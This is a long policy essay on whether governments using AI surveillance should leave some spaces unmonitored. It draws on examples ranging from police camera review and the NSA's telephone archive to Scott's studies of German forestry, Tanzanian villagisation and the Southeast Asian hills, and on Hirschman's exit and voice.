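# Whether AI-Enabled Governance Should Deliberately Leave Some Spaces Unmonitored

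## What an unmonitored space is, and why AI makes it a choice

An unmonitored space is a place, channel, activity or amount that an authority could observe but chooses not to. Until recently, governments rarely had to make that choice, because watching people took too much labour. They now hold recordings of much of public life, and AI lets them review those recordings with little labour.

The investigation of the London riots of August 2011 shows how much work it took to review camera footage when software could do little of it. The Metropolitan Police gathered more than 200,000 hours of footage from shops, local authorities, buses and mobile phones. O'Mahony and Berkoff's *Metropolitan Police makes huge advances in use of CCTV in investigations* describes a team of 633 at its peak, whose officers watched for eight to ten hours a day. At that pace, watching everything once would take one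 officer 20,000 to 25,000 working days, and officers then went back through the footage to follow each suspect. Camera evidence led to around 4,000 arrests, and according to IFSEC Insider's *London Riots*, only one of those identifications came from automatic facial recognition.

In June 2026 the British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre meant to spread AI through the police forces of England and Wales. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* reports an early trial in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours. At that rate, reviewing the riot footage would take about a month, or less with more machines. This is only a rough estimate, because the announcement gives no error rate and looking for one kidnapping is a narrower job than cataloguing thousands of offences. In 2011 the police watched the footage because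 there had been a riot. They didn't have enough officers to watch footage of ordinary days as well, but AI is removing that limit.

### The falling cost of reading

Recording became easy well before reviewing the records did. American police body cameras have produced millions of hours of video, and people never watch the vast majority of it, according to Michigan Public's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). About 70% of investigators say they lack the time to review all the digital evidence they collect, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026). FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, receives roughly four million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them, as McKenzie points out in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. "Practical obscurity" is the protection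 people get when a record exists but finding and reading it is too much work. That protection was never complete, since US immigration agents run about a million searches a year on FinCEN's database of these reports.

Video surveillance has changed most. Older software offered a few dozen preset searches, such as for a number plate or a known face. Newer systems accept a description in ordinary language, such as one man handing another a bag, or a vehicle that keeps passing the same spot. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) quotes a European official whose country uses such a system on its own cities: "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that Chinese police are adding the same capability to cameras they already own, and that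 a manager at the camera maker Hikvision said officers no longer need to review footage by hand.

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to do this to a whole country. He assumes 100 million cameras in the United States, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units in which AI models take in data) per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Each camera would then produce about 3.2 billion tokens a year, which would cost about $315 to process, for a national total of a little over $30 billion. Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, which would reduce the total to about $300 million in two years. His estimate leaves out the cost of getting access to the cameras and moving the video, and one frame every ten seconds would miss a good deal. The steep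 fall in prices may also not continue. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, a large government could afford the total, but it could never have hired enough people to do the same work.

Some people can still escape detection even though AI makes surveillance data easier to analyze. Israel used these tools on hacked traffic cameras to help locate Iran's supreme leader in February 2026, but during the war in Gaza its most sophisticated systems failed to find the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar. Israeli troops killed him in what the military called a chance encounter. People can still hide by writing notes by hand and covering their faces. Most people don't take these precautions, so the loss of practical obscurity mainly affects them.

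### Four ways of leaving people alone

In this report, *monitoring* means systematically observing what people do, by humans or machines, so that someone can act on it. *Enforcement* is acting on what monitoring shows. *Legibility*, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott, is how far a state can observe, record and act on the people and land it governs. *Opacity* is how far people in a society in fact go unseen by the state, whatever the law says. A country with weak privacy law and widespread encryption may be as opaque as one with strong law and little encryption.

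Debates about privacy often run together four policies that protect people in different ways.

An authority can decline to collect data at all, so that nobody can misuse it later. Google used to hold a location history for hundreds of millions of users, accurate to about 20 metres and updated every two minutes. American police used "geofence" warrants to make the company identify phones that had been near a crime scene. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Google has since left the data on users' own devices, so a warrant directed at Google no longer produces it.

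An authority can also collect data and leave it unread. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did roughly this with its bulk archive of American telephone records. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of twenty-two designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism, according to Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*. People's privacy then depends on a rule or on the labor of reading the data, and AI removes that labor. It also depends on nobody else gaining access. Israel read the footage from Tehran's cameras, which belonged to the Iranian state. Iran had also hacked cameras in Israel, but The Irish Times reports that those hacks were of limited use because Iran could not process the stream of images.

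Reading data without acting on it is another distinct case. Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, has installed roughly 90,000 automated licence-plate readers, which log about twenty billion plates a month. Software reads every plate, but the police can be pursuing only a small fraction of the drivers. The rest are monitored but left alone because whoever holds the data shows restraint or has no interest in them.

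Lastly, a state can let people leave. Some of the earliest evidence of resistance to written records comes from Mesopotamia, where people moved to remote areas to avoid taxation, forced labour and conscription. Leaving protects the privacy of those who stay only to the extent that the ruler fears they will follow.

AI has the greatest effect on data that an authority collects but does not read. Much of what goes unmonitored today falls into this category, mostly without anyone having decided that it should.

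### Why opacity tends to fall by default

The economist Eric Alston and the political scientist Federica Carugati (2026) argue in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* that when nobody decides what to leave unmonitored, democracies drift toward visibility, even if their courts and legislatures are not biased in that direction. New means of observation arrive suddenly, and agencies adopt them because they help with work the agencies already do. Corrections come through statutes, court rulings and policy reviews, which have three defects.

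Legal limits on surveillance come late, and a later rule does not undo the arrests and prosecutions that came before it. A limit on collection restricts what the state may gather next but seldom affects the data it already holds. And a rule that binds one agency does not bind every other agency with access to the same data. Alston and Carugati cite the practice of building a second trail of evidence to hide that a lead came from surveillance. They also cite a lawsuit alleging that Oregon's state police let federal immigration authorities search state databases for years, in tension with the state's sanctuary law.

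They therefore argue that mistakes toward visibility last longer than mistakes toward privacy. A legislature that restricts the state too much can lift the restriction the next year, but if it restricts the state too little, an archive builds up and agencies and suppliers come to depend on it. Suppose lawmakers make five equal-sized errors toward privacy and five toward visibility. If they later reverse four of the privacy errors but only one of the visibility errors, the country ends up three steps closer to full visibility, even though the original errors favored neither side.

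Alston and Carugati also argue that opacity is falling faster and faster, and that an accelerating drift must sooner or later outrun any correction. They write *O*(*t*) for opacity at time *t*, and describe the drift as a negative first derivative and the present danger as a negative second derivative. The notation makes the idea precise but does not prove it, and nobody has measured *O*. Opacity cannot drop below zero, so the acceleration cannot go on forever, and the conclusion also requires that corrections do not speed up. Their claim about lasting errors is better supported. They document several visibility errors that persisted, but they offer only plausible mechanisms, and no worked case, for privacy errors that lawmakers quickly undid.

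Their main example is the NSA's telephone archive. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, and Section 215 let the government demand records relevant to an investigation. By 2006 the government was using it to collect records of who called whom, when, and for how long, for nearly all American calls. The Intercept (2015) dates the programme itself to 2001. The public learned of it only in June 2013, from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. By then a secret court had renewed the programme more than thirty times, under fourteen judges. Congress voted to end bulk collection in June 2015, nearly fourteen years after it had created the authority.

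That correction was certainly late, but whether it also failed to affect records already collected is less clear than Alston and Carugati suggest. They are right that the statute did not itself close the archive, but an agency can choose to close one, and the NSA did. It decided that its analysts would lose access to the old records on 29 November 2015, the same day that bulk collection stopped, according to the Department of Justice (2015). In a statement that Lawfare published, the agency also undertook to destroy the archive once lawsuits no longer obliged it to keep the data. The ODNI's *Minimization Procedures Applicable to the Retention of Bulk Metadata*, from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, confirms that nobody could use the records for intelligence analysis in the interim. So the archive outlasted the programme partly because opponents of the programme were suing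 over it. The regime that replaced bulk collection was narrower, but it still produced more than 434 million records in 2018 under one of its two provisions.

The geofence cases fit the theory better. Police geofence requests to Google grew from a handful in 2016 to more than 11,000 in 2020. The Supreme Court did not rule on them until 29 June 2026, when it held six to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining such location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment. The ruling will probably not help Okello Chatrie, because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. The quickest correction in the record came from Google, which by then had stopped holding the data and so made the technique largely useless against its own users.

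### When citizens ask for more monitoring

A drift toward visibility is a failure only if people did not want it, and often they did. Alston and Carugati concede this, citing alerts for abducted children, sex offender registries, and plate readers used to recover stolen cars. They object to visibility that nobody chose, but say that a public can legitimately choose extensive monitoring after deliberating.

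On that standard PoliceAI looks much better than the telephone archive. Ministers announced it, published its budget of £75 million over three years, and promised a public register of the AI tools that police use. In the announcement they referred to "public consent at every step", but they described no step at which the public could refuse. Plate readers fall somewhere between the two. Thousands of local authorities each bought cameras for reasons they could defend, and no electorate voted on the national network that resulted. Voters can evidently still respond after such a network is built, if they know enough about it to object. Once its scale became known, some towns removed their cameras, and Oregon's plate-reader statute, the first comprehensive one in any state, took effect in March 2026.

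Opinion polls do not settle what people want. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government uses their data, and 61% doubted that anything they did would make a difference. Such resignation is weak evidence that people consent, and general concern is weak evidence that they would give up the search for a stolen car.

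The theory is therefore much weaker against monitoring that a government proposes openly and voters accept. It still applies to how the recordings are used and how long they are kept. People who ask for cameras to find stolen cars have not asked for immigration searches, and if they change their minds in ten years, the archive will still exist. A majority may also sincerely want the police to watch a minority, and a test based on what the majority prefers gives that minority no protection. Any case for protecting them has to rest on the benefits of unmonitored spaces.

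### The arguments and the cases

People on the spot know things that a central planner cannot write down, and they need room to act on them. Rulers have a reason to govern tolerably when people can leave. Some useful methods begin as breaches of the rules and survive because no superior saw them early on. Laws sometimes punish conduct that later generations accept, and the change may depend on people having lived that way undetected. Surveillance also causes harms, including the *chilling effect*, in which people refrain from lawful acts because they think someone may be watching. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that technology may one day let a few people cause mass destruction easily, in which case leaving even one room unmonitored could be too dangerous.

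The first cases, scientific forestry and planned villages, concern how much a planner loses by seeing only what the plan records. The hill peoples of Southeast Asia help answer whether escape protected anyone from the state. A Chinese factory and a Chinese village, where workers and farmers hid what they were doing, provide evidence on whether concealment helps people find better methods. The case of East Germany's informers allows estimates of how much surveillance damages trust and the economy. The history of same-sex relationships and of cannabis tests the claim about moral change, including whether that change needed secrecy or only lenient enforcement.

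The next case is Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone, which is the strongest form of the opposing view. Controls on synthetic DNA and AI chips raise the possibility of monitoring a few dangerous inputs instead of people. The main question about the European Union's law on scanning messages is whether a legislature can exempt encrypted channels and still protect children. Cash and the planned offline digital euro are an attempt to limit the size of an unmonitored space. The last case is conversations with AI systems, where the provider already holds the text and can read all of it by machine, so any privacy the user has depends on what the provider decides.

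## Scientific forestry and planned villages: what central plans fail to see

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott studied large government schemes that failed because planners worked from a simplified record of the land and people they governed. Two of his cases, German forestry and Tanzania's compulsory villages, are standard evidence for the claim that officials should leave people room to act on what they know. Both support that claim, but they give less support to the claim that officials should not monitor people.

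### Counting timber in Germany

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony measured the timber in their forests to work out how much revenue it could yield each year. In one method Scott describes, assistants walked through the forest in a line and drove a nail into every tree, using five colours for five sizes. The forester subtracted the leftover nails of each colour from the number handed out to find how many trees of each size he had. Foresters then multiplied each count by the amount of timber they had calculated for a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of that size.

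Old mixed forests did not fit these tables well, so foresters began to grow forests that did. They cleared the undergrowth and planted straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. Crews could then fell and replant by following simple instructions. Peasants lost grazing, food, medicines and raw materials, none of which the tables had included.

The first planting grew very well because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up over centuries. Spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so the problems became clear only with the second planting, roughly a century after the start. The forester Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes, estimated that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 percent. Uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters later tried to replace some of what they had removed by putting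 up nesting boxes for birds and raising ant colonies.

Scott's account makes foresters look more united than they were. *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures* (Jönsson, 2024) reports that some were already warning of disease and exhausted soil in German plantations in the 1880s. Its main subject is Henrik Hesselman, a Swedish government scientist who wanted the highest possible yields and helped set up a national forest inventory. Hesselman thought monocultures were irrational. After a research tour in 1921, he described their trees as "standing like soldiers in straight lines", and he recommended mixing beech into conifer stands because the leaves fertilise the soil. He favoured clearcutting only in northern Sweden, where he believed the soil needed sunlight to release its nitrogen.

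Hesselman reached these site-by-site conclusions by observing more of the forest than the timber tables covered, including its humus and bacteria. One scientist's writings can't show how common his views were, and others later used his research to justify large-scale clearcutting. Still, his career suggests that the forestry disaster came from a narrow measure and a uniform remedy, not from state observation itself.

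### Moving farmers into villages in Tanzania

Most rural Tanzanians in the 1960s lived in scattered homesteads. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to live in villages, where the government could supply schools, clinics and clean water, and where farmers could work together with modern methods. At first he insisted that nobody should be forced to move. In late 1973 he made moving compulsory, and over about three years the government resettled at least five million people. Officials sometimes burned or demolished houses so that families could not go back.

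The government judged its progress by how many people it had moved into villages. Officials under pressure to raise that number chose sites that were easy to reach and supervise, often along roads, and laid out the houses in rows. According to Scott, about 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent cultivation, and many farmers had to walk a long way to reach any usable plot.

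On their old land, the farmers had known which soils held water, when to shift to a new field, and which crops to grow together so that one would survive if another failed. Much of this local knowledge lost its value when they moved, and they became more dependent on agricultural officers who knew the new sites no better than they did.

This failure became visible within a few harvests. Tanzania imported large amounts of food between 1973 and 1975, and Nyerere remarked that the money spent on it would have bought every family a cow. But a drought struck in 1973 and 1974 and oil prices rose sharply at the same time, so the imports are not a reliable measure of the damage. The poor siting of the villages is better evidence, because it would have reduced harvests in any year.

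### How the damage happens, and when

In both cases, planners wanted something hard to measure, a productive forest or a prosperous countryside, and substituted a quantity that was easy to count. They then reshaped the forest or countryside to increase that quantity and make it easier to count. This destroyed things nobody had counted, some of which turned out to be necessary for the result the planners wanted.

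Neither failure showed up early in the figures planners tracked. Timber yields rose for a whole generation of trees, and the number of Tanzanians in villages rose every month. A failure like this stays hidden for as long as the uncounted resource lasts, which was about a century for forest soil and a season or two for a household's store of grain.

People can also do the reshaping themselves. Revolutionary France taxed houses by their doors and windows, because a collector could count them from outside and their number roughly tracked the house's size. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott writes that rural health suffered for more than a century.

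Scott argues that legibility leads to disaster only when combined with three other conditions: a "high-modernist" ideology, meaning great confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines; a government willing and able to use force; and a civil society too weak to resist. Tanzania met all four conditions to some degree. In 1969 its ruling party banned an association of villages that farmers in the Ruvuma region had organised themselves. Soviet collectivisation met the conditions more fully and killed millions.

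AI most directly affects the first condition, because it makes people far more legible. Scott's argument implies that this is dangerous mainly where the other three conditions are present or developing.

### Hayek's argument and Scott's

The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related case against central planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that nobody could assemble the information that some socialist economists believed would let a planning board set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Much of it consists of passing facts known only to people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows of a half-empty lorry or a shopkeeper who knows of surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Khaleej Times quotes his remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Hayek concluded that the people who have the knowledge should make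 the decisions, and that market prices could coordinate those decisions.

An editor introducing Scott's *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* notes that Scott tried hard to disclaim any affinity with Hayek but ended up corroborating Hayek's view of central planning. One important difference is that Hayek was mostly concerned with facts, which people could in principle report given enough time, while Scott was concerned with *mētis*, his term for the practical skill that people gain by doing something for years and often cannot put into words.

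They also disagreed about markets. Scott thought that large-scale capitalism simplifies the world as much as the state does, provided that simplifying is profitable. The forestry example supports him. A private owner who followed timber prices would have had much the same reason to plant spruce, because the market put no price on soil fungi. Hayek's remedy looks stronger in Tanzania, where farmers choosing their own plots and crops would probably have avoided the worst sites.

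### What accurate records make possible

Scott accepted that a government needs legibility to do good as well as harm. It cannot vaccinate children without knowing where they live, and people who lack papers may struggle to prove they own land or qualify for a pension. Researchers have since tried to measure the benefits of legibility.

The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measure legibility by how accurately a census records people's ages. They set out an early form of this approach in *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013). Where the state knows little about its people, census-takers record many rounded ages, such as 30 or 45. The Myers index measures this rounding. If ages are accurate, each final digit should account for about 10 percent of the population. The index adds up how far each digit's share departs from 10 percent and halves the total, so it runs from 0 to 90.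 If 28 percent of recorded ages end in 0 and 8 percent end in each of the other digits, the index is (18 + 9 × 2) / 2 = 18.

For an article published in 2017, they applied such measures to 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012, according to the study notes in Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*. States with more accurate age data collected more tax and provided more public goods. Schooling may explain part of this correlation, since educated people are more likely to know their exact age and may also earn more and pay more tax. Broadstreet's *State capacity* describes a similar finding by other researchers, that countries which already had land registers when they became democracies provided better public goods afterwards.

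An experiment in Liberia gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. The government had a newly digitised property database, and researchers randomly varied the tax notices that owners received. *Becoming Legible to the State* (2024) reports that adding the owner's name and a photograph of the property raised the payment rate from 2 percent to almost 10 percent, but only when the notice also spelled out the penalties for not paying. The state had to identify owners and also convince them that it would act. Even with this notice, about nine owners in ten did not pay. A later version of the paper (Okunogbe, 2025) adds that the scheme paid for itself within a year and still had an effect in the fourth.

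Better records do not always raise more revenue. Napoleonic France began a huge land survey to rationalize taxation, and completing it took about forty years. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) finds that the survey did not increase total revenue and reduced it in the short run, though it had positive local effects in the long run and helped communities carry out public works. The study attributes this to political instability, which can confine the benefits of legibility to the local level.

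Together, these studies make it hard to defend a general preference for illegible societies. A poor state that can't find its taxpayers will struggle to fund clinics. But none of the studies examined anything close to the continuous observation that AI permits. They concern names, ages and property boundaries, all of which a state could record while leaving most of daily life unobserved.

### Whether AI escapes the problem

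Eighteenth-century officials simplified partly because clerks could handle only a few numbers for each tree or household. Machine learning removes much of that limit. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, accept that machine learning discards much less information than a bureaucracy does. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and what people watch can in principle create new ones, so nobody has to fix the categories in advance.

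Farrell and Fourcade think the main danger is losing feedback. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them Black, a practice called redlining. People could see the pattern on a map and organise against it. A lender that uses machine learning may now score an applicant partly on the average battery level of her phone. She is unlikely to know this and has no obvious group of applicants to protest with. Finer categories may therefore reduce crude errors but also weaken the resistance that, on Scott's account, stops bad schemes.

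Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) challenge Hayek most directly, in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They model a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés, and ask who should own, and so control, the assets. If headquarters cannot acquire what a manager knows, the model supports Hayek, and the business does better when managers own their cafés.

The answer can change once AI turns that knowledge into data. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get alone. With two managers and a standard rule for dividing the proceeds, her incentive to invest includes a term proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the café and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns it. Central ownership is therefore sure to be better when λ > 1 + 3α.

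Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If it can handle only *K* cafés out of *N*, the condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, coordination has to multiply returns by about 12 before central ownership is sure to do better if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only by about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI both makes local knowledge transferable and raises *K*. They point out that in the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. That example and Walmart's central control of its stock predate modern AI, so they show that information technology can centralise decisions, but not how far AI will do so. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some local advantages to last, for instance where cases are rare or a decision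 cannot wait for a distant controller.

The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks knowledge could just as well flow outwards. In many franchises, the local routines are already in a manual, and headquarters has the knowledge about marketing and supply chains that is hard to write down. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he argues that AI could give a single restaurant owner the forecasting ability of a large company. Which effect is larger probably depends on who has access to capable models and who holds the data.

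Neither side of this exchange addresses what went wrong in the forests. The café model assumes that everyone can recognise a good result, but the foresters' results looked excellent for eighty years. A learning system trained on timber yields from the first planting would have recommended more spruce, however detailed its data on each tree. To do better, it would have needed soil measurements and someone to specify that the next century's timber mattered. Walker makes a similar reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in *Context Engineering*, arguing that AI can process anything but someone has to decide what information it needs.

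Someone also has to decide what the system should aim for. Coyle (2022), in *Socializing Data*, observes that governments often leave their aims vague on purpose so that people who disagree can still act together. Officials may allocate public housing partly by need and partly by ability to pay the rent without ranking the two. A machine-learning system must be given an explicit target, and Coyle expects it to game that target more effectively than any bureaucrat. Current language models can work from loosely worded instructions, which weakens the point about explicit targets. But whoever writes the instructions still chooses the aims, and the people affected may have no say.

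Even a model that can read every complaint in an agency's files will miss those the agency didn't record. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined twenty-two documents about three American public programmes: a tool in Allegheny County that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment, a police surveillance project in Detroit, and Oakland's rules on police surveillance technology. They found that agencies recorded attendance figures and comments that fitted existing categories, but tended to filter out demands not to deploy a system at all. Detroit ran a fully documented consultation that changed nothing, while Oakland did somewhat better. Pandey and Saxena chose the cases for their differences and interpreted the texts themselves, so the study can't show how common such filtering is.

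AI therefore weakens one cause of the failures Scott describes, the need to reduce people and places to a few numbers. It helps much less when planners choose bad aims, when damage takes decades to appear, or when officials would rather not record objections.

### Being seen and being optimised

An authority can hurt people by finding them, or by rearranging their lives to improve a metric. These harms require different protections, and Scott's book contains clear examples of both.

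In 1941 the statistical office of Amsterdam, then under German occupation, produced a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The occupiers later deported most of the city's Jews. The map was harmful because it was accurate, though Scott remarks that the same information could have been used to feed people. The residents it showed would have been safer if the city had never held the records, and finer or fairer measurement would not have helped them.

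Scientific forestry damaged forests by replanting everything to one pattern, not by counting trees. The natural remedies are to keep varied stands, try new methods on small plots and observe more than timber. An unmonitored forest would have done no better than a monitored one that foresters left alone.

Tanzania falls between the two. The farmers mainly needed the freedom to choose where to live and what to plant. A government that mapped every field but left those choices to the farmers would have done little damage, and its agronomists might have learned something. Hayek's argument doesn't rule out monitoring either, since a shopkeeper can use what she knows while the tax office reads her accounts, as long as she still makes the decisions. Making use of local knowledge therefore requires limits on enforcement, but monitoring can continue.

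That conclusion assumes that officials who see people departing from a plan will let them. In Tanzania they did not, and a family that the resettlement teams failed to find kept its fields. Factory workers who hide a better method from their managers likewise expect to be stopped if they are seen. People can use their local knowledge openly where an authority has a record of restraint, or where courts and voters can restrain it, but elsewhere they may be able to use it only if nobody is watching.

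## The hills of Southeast Asia: escape from the state and the right to leave

People who can't trust officials to leave them alone may move where officials can't easily follow. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, Scott (2009) argued that people in Southeast Asia had been doing this for two thousand years, and that much of what outsiders considered primitive about the region's hill peoples was a way of avoiding the state. Historians agree that some people fled uphill, but dispute how many did and how much of hill life their flight explains.

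### Living beyond the reach of kings

Scott calls these uplands Zomia, a name he took from the scholar Willem van Schendel. They cover about 2.5 million square kilometres of land above roughly 300 metres, from Vietnam's Central Highlands to northeastern India, including parts of four Chinese provinces. About 100 million people from minorities such as the Akha, Hmong, Karen and Wa live there.

The valley kingdoms depended on irrigated rice. Grain was hard to move overland, so a king needed many people growing it near his capital. He taxed them, conscripted them and made them work on his building projects. He also captured people in war. After taking Vientiane in the 1820s, Siamese forces removed about 6,000 families to Siam.

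Kings tried to monitor the people they held. In the early seventeenth century, King Thalun of Burma ordered a register of taxable land and of his subjects' names, ages, birthdays and children. Other decrees forbade unauthorized moves, which would have made the register inaccurate. Thai and Burmese rulers tattooed men to show whom they served, and bounty hunters searched the forests for runaways. The king's officials weakened this system because they could profit from households missing from his lists. After a fire in Rangoon in 1810, they left 1,000 of the 2,500 houses out of a new housing census.

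Steep ground and thick forest slowed any army sent after people who left, and their crops also helped them escape the state. Irrigated rice stands above ground and ripens all at once, so a tax collector can find and take it. Cassava, a root crop from the Americas, can stay in the ground into its third year, and soldiers who burn the field destroy only the leaves. The Hmong grew opium poppies to sell, which thrive only above about 900 metres, but hill rice generally fails above 1,000. Maize let them settle another 300 metres up the slope.

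Scott interprets hill societies in the same way. Small, scattered groups with flexible ethnic identities had no single leader through whom a king could rule them. More controversially, he suggests that some peoples abandoned writing or chose to do without it because an oral history is easier to revise when a group needs new allies.

Scott warns that his account makes little sense after the Second World War, and in some places it stops applying earlier. Roads, railways, telephones and aircraft let governments reach people whom distance had protected. The change was uneven, and rebels held the Pegu Yoma, a forested range in the middle of Burma, until 1975. The hills had gone unmonitored because monitoring them cost too much, not because any ruler had chosen to leave them that way, and their inhabitants lost that protection when the cost fell.

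### How many people fled

*A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), by the historian Victor Lieberman, checked Scott's evidence and found very few reliable cases of people moving from Southeast Asian lowlands into the hills. Some of the groups Scott cites had fled from China, others had moved from one hill area to another, and several of Scott's sources describe migration without mentioning hills. *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a summary of the dispute, quotes Lieberman's conclusion that, except perhaps in central Vietnam, "this remains a rather limited record of displacement and flight".

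Runaways try to avoid being recorded, so sparse records don't show that few people fled. But Burmese officials reported other unauthorised movements in detail, and they would probably have noticed a large exodus to the hills. Scott used no Burmese-language sources. He put literacy in the region below 1 percent, while Lieberman estimates that about half of Burmese men could read in 1800.

Lieberman also compares Zomia with the interior of Borneo. People there practised shifting cultivation and spoke many local languages, much as in Zomia, but they had no predatory lowland state nearby. These traits can develop without anyone fleeing a state, so finding them in Zomia doesn't show that its people were fugitives.

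Other specialists object that Scott exaggerates the hostility between hill and valley peoples. Daniels (2013), in *Upland Peoples in the Making of History in Northern Continental Southeast Asia*, accepts that violence broke out in times of strain but considers cooperation more typical. Hill people served one small valley state in Yunnan as officials and mercenaries, and valley farmers in northern Laos relied on hill neighbours to harvest their rice. Daniels also finds little evidence that valley states depended on large-scale slave raids. Scott disagrees, and reports that war captives made up three-quarters of Chiang Mai's population in the late nineteenth century.

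The historian Mandy Sadan (2010) spent years studying Jinghpaw, a language of northern Burma, including the form people use in rituals. She found no sign that its speakers had ever given up writing, and the earliest colonial records describe chiefs using writing to deal with neighbouring powers. She accepts that people fled to the hills but doubts that flight produced hill society. Scott's theory has more support in northeastern India. According to *Colonialism and Its Unruly?* (2013), the Kuki people raided British territory when its expansion threatened their independence, and kept a protective belt of forest around their settlements.

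People therefore did flee to the hills, but probably fewer than Scott believed, and the claim that hill peoples designed their whole way of life around escape remains unproven.

People in the hills escaped the state's tax collectors but had no state to protect them from slave raiders. The Kachin and Karenni, two hill peoples, raided both valley villages and weaker hill groups for slaves. In the Chin Hills in the late nineteenth century, a slave cost as much as four head of cattle, a good gun or twelve pigs. Lieberman notes that hill raiders kept many of their captives instead of selling them to the valleys. Weaker groups built hidden stockades on ridges because they feared stronger hill groups as well as the valley states.

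### When leaving changes how rulers behave

Some rulers in Scott's account tried to keep people from leaving by treating them better. The princes of northern Thailand offered the Lawa and Karen peoples exemption from taxes and forced labour if they settled permanently and paid a yearly tribute. But the princes could not stop their own officials and slave-raiders from breaking the promise.

Other kings responded to flight by demanding more from those who remained. In the late sixteenth century the king of Pegu, in lower Burma, forced monks into his army and executed deserters. More farmers left, and his enemies sacked the city. The farmers' flight helped to destroy a bad government but did not improve it. Scott suggests that kings misjudged how much they could take because they knew little about what peasants could give, harvests varied, and no institution restrained them.

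In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *exit* (leaving a failing firm, organisation or state) from *voice* (staying and complaining). He thought easy exit often weakens voice, because people who can easily leave have little reason to risk trouble by protesting.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) shows when leaving and protesting work together. In the model, a state takes from a citizen something worth 1 to her. She can put up with the loss, which is worth 0 to her, or leave, which is worth *E*. She can also protest, which lowers the value of her outcome by *c*. Her staying is worth *L* to the state. If she protests, the state ends up with *L* if it gives back what it took, or 1 if it refuses and she leaves. The state therefore gives way only if she would really leave (*E* > 0) and it values her staying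 more than what it took (*L* > 1). She will protest rather than leave at once only if 1 − *c* is greater than *E*. Leaving has to be attractive enough to make her threat credible but not so attractive that she goes without complaining. The model also assumes that the state knows these values, and the king of Pegu evidently didn't know them.

East Germany in 1989 showed that exit can strengthen voice even when those who leave are not those who protest. Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Demonstrators in Leipzig, despite the state's many informers, chanted both "We want out" and "We're staying here". In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman reports activists' explanation that the second chant could mean "you won't get rid of us". He concluded that flight and protest had together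 brought down the regime, and acknowledged, as the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack had pointed out, that this contradicted his earlier tendency to treat them as rivals.

Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that mass departure gave people at home a focal point for protest, but that it encouraged protest only up to a certain level. If too many people go, few remain to organise. West Germany also treated East Germans as citizens as soon as they arrived, an advantage that most people leaving a dictatorship don't have.

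### Making the right to leave the main protection

Some philosophers would let communities live almost as they please, as long as their members can leave. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine that anyone could create a world with any inhabitants, and that any inhabitant could leave to create another. No world could exploit a useful member for long, because the members of another world would gain by offering her better terms. Real people can't create worlds, so Nozick proposes a framework of many voluntary communities. Each could have strict rules, but a central authority would stop them from attacking each other or holding members by force.

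Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), gives central authority an even smaller role. He pictures society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration, where communities need not be liberal or teach their children about other ways to live. He accepts that some communities will treat their members badly, but he thinks an authority strong enough to correct them all would be more dangerous, because it could impose its own mistakes on everyone.

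Susan Moller Okin answered this kind of argument in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002). In many closed groups, girls receive less schooling than boys, marry young, and learn from childhood that a woman's place is to obey. As a result, the people with the most reason to leave are the least able to. The group's leaders also give these women's complaints less weight because they know the women will stay. In the model, *E* is below zero for them.

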